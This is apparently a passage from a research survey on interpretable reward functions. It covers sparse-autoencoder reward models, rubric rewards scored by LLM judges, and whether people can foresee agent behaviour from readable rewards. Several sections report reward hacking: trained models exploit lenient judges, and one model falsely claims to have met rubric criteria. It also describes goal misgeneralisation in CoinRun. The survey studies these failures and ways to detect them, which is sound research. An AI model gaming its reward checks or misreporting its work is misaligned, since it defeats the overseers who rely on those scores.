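A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are not zero. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built this step into a reward model named SARM. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, removed all the later layers, and calculated the reward directly from the features:

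$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is a weight learned from comparisons. The sum is the whole reward, with no further computation after the features. *reward-lens*, by contrast, can only approximate an existing model's reward this way, because an autoencoder loses some information. *IR³* (2026) also splits a reward into sparse features, to find those behind reward hacking, and trains its autoencoder to lose little of the information that affects the reward.

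GPT-4o labelled SARM's features based on the text that activates them. It gave one feature with a positive weight the label "ethical considerations" and one with a negative weight the label "harmful actions and advice". Increasing the weight of a safety feature raised the rewards for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed other rewards.

However, the labels fit only loosely. Examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line inviting further questions, and a feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" also responds to advice on living under an alias. The larger version of SARM also has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active for one response, so a person can look up the biggest contributions to a score but can't read the whole function the way they could read a short tree.

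Movva and colleagues used far fewer features because they wanted to describe preference data rather than build the best reward model. Their method, WIMHF, starts from the difference between two responses' text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It reduces this difference to 32 features, about four of them active for any pair, and fits a weight to each. It scored 0.672 on average at predicting people's choices, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable features therefore achieved about two thirds of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing.

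One dataset included people's written explanations of their choices. At least one of the active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, against 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The researchers also used the method to find that refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots. Annotators for another dataset preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory preferences. When the researchers relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, the resulting reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

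Studies disagree about how much accuracy reward models lose by using sparse features. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly better than an ordinary reward model about twice its size (71.8). Wang, Mu and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy on preference-700K. They also measured how well each part's description predicted when that part would be active, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

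| Reward model | Choices predicted | Match with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 83.5% | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 84.8% | 0.29 |
| Sparse mixture | 83.8% | 0.38 |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 |

This comparison favours the mixtures, because Wang, Mu and colleagues built them on a network that was already a strong reward model. WIMHF is at a particular disadvantage because preference-700K includes mathematics and programming. Movva and colleagues had left out questions with objectively correct answers, since text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. On Reddit data, where style and tone matter more, WIMHF predicted 65.5% of choices, only about three percentage points fewer than the mixture with contribution contrast.

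### Criteria written in words

The descriptions of WIMHF's features are already close to written principles. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) skips the autoencoder. Instead, a language model reads comparisons from 33,000 conversations and names the preference behind each choice, such as "conciseness". The name alone doesn't show whether people wanted more or less of the quality, so the method also records a more detailed description.

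Developers can instead start from the criteria. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a response earns their points by avoiding them.

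Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The response warns of bleeding and suggests paracetamol, but does not mention a maximum dose or a doctor.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | No |
| Names a safer painkiller and its maximum dose | 2 | No |
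| Tells the user to stop taking the blood thinner | −5 | No |

The reward is (5 + 5)/15, or about 0.67. If the judge overlooks the missing dose, it rises to 12/15, or 0.80. If the judge is accurate but the response also includes a stock sentence about asking a pharmacist, it rises to 13/15, or about 0.87. A false statement about how the two drugs interact would not change the reward, because no criterion covers it.

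Some reward models, with or without a rubric, write out their reasoning before choosing a response. A language model generates each token from those before it, so the reasoning can influence the choice. But Lai and colleagues found that such models often made the right choice for the wrong reasons.

General language models acting as judges have been about as accurate as ordinary reward models. On RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 83.3, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary model that ArmoRM was built on. On RewardBench 2, GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, compared with 71.8 for the best ordinary model with about eight billion parameters. The judges' criteria and reasoning are in plain language, but the judge that applies them is itself a large neural network.

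### Do the stated criteria determine the score?

If a judge applies a criterion, reversing the criterion should usually reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations, changing only the criterion. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and in 32.2% for responses written by Llama. Some verdicts may have been right to stay the same, since a response that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". A small language model also wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, flip rates this low suggest that the verdict often depended on something other than the criterion, such as the judge's general impression of the response.

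*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed only the numbers attached to a rubric's levels, so that a low number meant good quality. The researchers converted the resulting scores back and compared them with the original ones. They also ran each judge twice on the original scale to measure how much its scores varied by chance. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores matched the originals no more closely than the two ordinary runs matched each other, and every judge was affected to some degree. The numbers therefore influenced the scores, even though the rubric defined what each level meant.

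The same rubric can also act as a fairly strict reward with one judge and a very lenient one with another. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 62%. In nearly all of its errors, Qwen accepted criteria that the panel had rejected.

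*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A judge assessed ten solutions ten times each, and its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. Solutions with correct final answers also met significantly more of the criteria. The verdicts thus contained little random noise and were related to quality. But a judge that always decides by overall impression would also be consistent and give better solutions more points.

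Several proposals tie the score more closely to the text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes how the judge should interpret each criterion, requires supporting evidence from the response, and adjusts the scores to match how human raters use the scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses another model to check whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. This can catch contradictions, but a judge could still reach its verdict first and then write an explanation that fits.

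### The return of hand-written rewards

A rubric is a hand-written reward, even when a language model writes it. People can read and correct its terms and weights, but it can fail in the same ways as other hand-written rewards. In particular, a judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions a study in which criteria about users' trust predicted commercial results but criteria about technical ability did not.

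For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the judge with a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as highly effective. Anyone can read the rule, but it checks only the final answer or the test results, so it can reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, or code that handles only the tested cases. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite work in which models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious, so progress during training doesn't prove that a check rewards the right thing.

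Their own experiments show how agents exploit rubrics. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the judge's newly accepted criteria all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini stopped improving at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

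The judges had explained each verdict. This did not prevent them from wrongly accepting 53,447 criteria, but it helped the researchers understand and classify the errors afterwards. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, as in the ibuprofen example, where the dose was missing. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The proportions were similar for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

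A model can also claim to have met the criteria without doing so. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly made such claims even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight of its responses received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished those responses. The researchers regraded such responses with a judge required to quote supporting text for each criterion and instructed not to reward claims alone.

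Better judging does not help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the version trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered conciseness by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.9.

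The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 28% to 43% for things to include and fell from 52% to 50% for things to avoid. Responses became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the panel's own tastes affected the comparison without rubrics. But people could have found the imbalance by reading the rubrics before training began, and it would have been harder to find in an ordinary reward model.

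Developers can watch for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge and treats a widening gap as a sign of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric visible, then measured how likely it was to produce the same responses without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rose and fell with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of their peak.

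Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study how to prevent reward hacking under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubrics for faults and repairs them before training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding more criteria about what to avoid, but they have not tested this. They note that listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

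## Does a readable reward function let people foresee what an agent will do?

People can understand a reward tree or a rubric well and still be poor at foreseeing what an agent will do. They learn what earns points by reading it, but they also have to work out which behaviour would earn the most points in total and whether an agent will learn that behaviour in training.

### A robot, a charger and a stairwell

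A robot starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, and its charger is in the bottom left corner. The square between them is an open stairwell, and a table blocks the center square. The robot gets 5 points for reaching the charger and loses 5 for falling down the stairwell, and either event ends the episode. It also loses 3 points for every time step, even if it stands still. This reward function is easy to read, and most readers would conclude that the designer wants the robot to charge quickly and avoid the stairs.

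The best policy is to fall down the stairs. The route to the charger goes round the table and takes six steps, so it earns 5 − 6 × 3 = −13. The fall takes one step and earns −5 − 3 = −8. If someone removes the table, the route to the charger shrinks to four steps and earns −7, so going to the charger becomes the best policy. The reward function is the same in both cases, so predicting the behaviour also requires a map and some arithmetic.

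Reducing the penalty for each step to 1 point makes reaching the charger the best choice even with the table in place, with a total of −1 compared with −6 for falling. But a trained agent may still fall. Suppose that each episode ends after 20 steps and that the agent never gets all the way round the table while exploring. It has then experienced only falls, which can lose as few as 6 points, and aimless wandering, which loses 20, so it learns to fall.

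A reader may also have false beliefs about the agent's environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has mixed up the switches will reward pressing the wrong one, and a reader with the same false belief will approve. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that in some cases no reward can both look right to the person and produce the right behaviour. But their example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch, because a reward for reaching the safe state would succeed whichever switch leads there.

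### Predicting behaviour from a short reward

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise can write rewards and predict which behaviour would earn the most reward. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The three tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to transport a passenger without running out of battery. Each reward was a table of scores for taking an action while some fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. For comparison, participants also worked with goals, which were lists of facts that should be true at the end.

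Half of the participants saw a reward or a goal and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. The other half watched a video and wrote a reward and a goal that would produce the behaviour in it. Two smaller follow-ups changed the writing task.

| Task | Participants | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |
| Writing | 15 | 18% | 47% |
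| Writing, with changing facts highlighted in the videos | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, suitcase task only, with scores for facts but not actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main writing task, people often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later put it down. Highlighting the changes largely solved this. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts can specify and interpret rewards about as well as goals. However, writing rewards took people about 80% longer than writing goals, and most preferred goals.

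The 91% is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Nothing happened by chance, the agents could not get stuck in loops, and participants only had to recognise the right behaviour. In the stairwell example, someone might pick the fall after comparing the returns of three videos, but never think of it without them. The rewards were also correct for ordinary tasks, so participants may sometimes have chosen the most sensible video without adding up any scores.

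Experts had more trouble predicting which of two rewards would train better agents. In the grid world of hunger and thirst, the practitioners studied by Muslimani and colleagues chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the 11 made no mistakes, but 55% did no better than chance. Six spent longer on this task than when they also had an alignment score, yet chose worse. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

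These results are not directly comparable with those of Rani and colleagues. The practitioners had to predict the results of three learning algorithms, averaged over many settings, and some of the rewards they saw contained the common mistake of rating each state by itself. But each reward was only a few numbers long, so length can't explain why the rewards were hard to judge.

### Longer rewards and simpler explanations

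*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but showing all or nearly all of it increased their workload. Among the other approaches, abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding best and also reduced workload when the reward was complex.

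This result supports readable rewards because a short tree or weighted sum gives people the information directly. It also suggests that a tree with hundreds of leaves would lose much of the benefit, even though every rule in it is readable.

An abstraction makes a reward easier to take in by leaving out detail. Suppose a robot collects four equally common kinds of sample, worth 9, 7, 3 and 1 points. A full explanation needs two bits of information to distinguish the four kinds. Grouping them into "good ones, worth about 8" and "poor ones, worth about 2" takes only one bit, but every value is off by a point. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, call the amount of information "complexity" and the error "distortion". They used a program to generate explanations that trade complexity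 off against distortion, and tested these on people in two settings, a grid to navigate and a set of coloured samples to collect.

In both settings, more complex explanations were associated with a higher workload, and distortion was significantly correlated with how well people understood the reward's features. Distortion was correlated with their understanding of the resulting behaviour only in the grid, so more accurate explanations of the reward were not reliably associated with better predictions of behaviour. The researchers note that the explanations for the coloured samples used more complicated pictures, which may account for the difference.

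### Finding faults

An assessor needs to notice when a reward is wrong. The best test of this would be to plant a fault in a readable reward, ask people to find it, and compare them with people who have only an opaque model and its test results. None of the studies described here did this. The closest, *ASQ-IT* (2023), planted faults in agents instead. It combined two trained agents into one that changed its behaviour after a certain event, and asked participants to identify the event by searching for video clips of the agent.

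*ACTER* (2024) shows that a more informative explanation need not make people better at diagnosing an agent's failures. Participants without expertise saw examples of car crashes in a simulated highway task. For one group, the explanations showed different actions that would have avoided the crash, while for the other they showed only which actions had caused it. Participants then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which earlier action should have been different. The two groups did almost equally well, with 42.6% and 42.2% correct. The explanations were about an agent's actions, so the result doesn't show how well people would find faults in a reward function.

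### Readable code and strange behaviour

Language models now write rewards as short computer programs, which a programmer can read line by line. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks methods for producing such programs on simulated robot tasks. In most of these methods, a language model writes eight rewards, a separate program trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the most successful reward based on the results. Five rounds produce 40 trained policies.

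In one run on a button-pressing task, all eight of the first reward functions passed the automatic checks, but the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. The checks mainly tested whether the code worked, so a careful reader might have been better at telling the good reward functions from the bad.

Comparing the code with a trusted reward would not have helped much. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the researchers used the EPIC distance to compare the written rewards with each task's hand-written reference reward. The distance was about 0.2 for most methods and 0.65 for random rewards. But among the written rewards, closeness to the reference was almost unrelated to how well the trained policy did (a correlation of −0.08). The researchers measured the distance only on steps that a competent policy takes, so it could miss differences that matter while an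 agent is still learning.

They also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, 0.36 on Assistax (robots caring for patients) and 0.26 on HumanoidBench (a human-shaped robot walking or crawling). The Assistax figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.76.

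On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Low ratings were common across the benchmark, where 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. To test whether the learning algorithm caused the unnatural behaviour, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both reached comparable scores, so the reference rewards themselves permit such behaviour.

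The reference reward for walking favours an upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and little effort. Each term is sensible and easy to read, but together they don't require the robot to face forwards or to put one foot in front of the other. A reader could have noticed this by asking what else would satisfy all three terms. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict behaviour from the code, so their results don't show how often readers would have missed the gap.

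In another case, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. People can't see such a force on video, which is one reason the ratings on Assistax agreed poorly with the scores. With a readable reward, they can check whether it has terms for contact force. The reference reward for this task does, so finding them would have falsely reassured a reader who didn't also calculate whether they outweighed what the robot gained by pressing hard.

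The raters agreed well on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). Someone adding "move naturally" to a reward would therefore have to decide what "naturally" means.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a reward with no faults doesn't determine what an agent learns. In the video game CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, which is exactly what the designers wanted, but during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway (recounted in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps the skills it learned but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in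 training.

Training could not correct the agent, because "collect the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward in every training level. Adding a few levels where the coin is not at the end may not be enough to correct it. Suppose one level in every 1,000 has the coin elsewhere, and the coin is worth 1 point. A policy that always runs to the end earns 0.999 on average, only 0.001 less than the best policy. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well produce this policy instead.

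*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different training objective, which looks at the level where a policy falls furthest short of the best possible return:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

Here θ is a level and J(π, θ) is the average return of policy π in that level. In the example, running to the end earns 0 in the unusual level and the best policy earns 1, so running to the end has a largest shortfall of 1, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average return can lead to goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the largest shortfall cannot. In its grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly varied levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods based on the largest shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find the intended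 policy.

This remedy works only if the possible levels include some in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. A readable reward can help designers think of such levels. If they know that the reward is for getting the coin, and see that the coin is always at the end, they can suspect that the agent will confuse the two and test this by moving the coin. With an opaque reward model, they would first have to work out whether it rewards getting the coin or reaching the end of the level.

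### What a reader can check

A readable reward lets people calculate the return of any behaviour they can describe, before anyone trains an agent. They can compare a robot that walks with one that hops backwards, or a detour with a fall down the stairs, and change the reward if the worse behaviour scores higher. These comparisons can prove that a reward is faulty, but not that it is sound, because training may find a behaviour that nobody thought to compare. In a small grid, a program can compute the best policy exactly, so people don't have to think of every behaviour themselves. In a complex environment, the only practical way to search for the best policy is usually to train an agent, and people must then work out again whether any bad behaviour comes from the reward or from a failure to learn.

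Readers also can't tell how much a fault will matter just by noticing it. A developer who rejected every reward with a visible error would have discarded the aircraft tree that missed the ideal following distance, although its agents flew well.

After training, a readable reward can show why particular behaviour scored as it did. Bewley and colleagues took one of the rare flights in which the aircraft dropped below the safe altitude and listed which of the tree's rules applied at each of its 20 steps. The reward rose for the first 16 steps as the aircraft approached its target, then fell sharply when the altitude went below 50. The researchers suggest that such a list could be useful to a pilot, and they know of no method that could extract such a compact explanation from a neural network. The list shows that the reward correctly penalised the descent, but someone would have to examine the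 agent to find out why it descended anyway.
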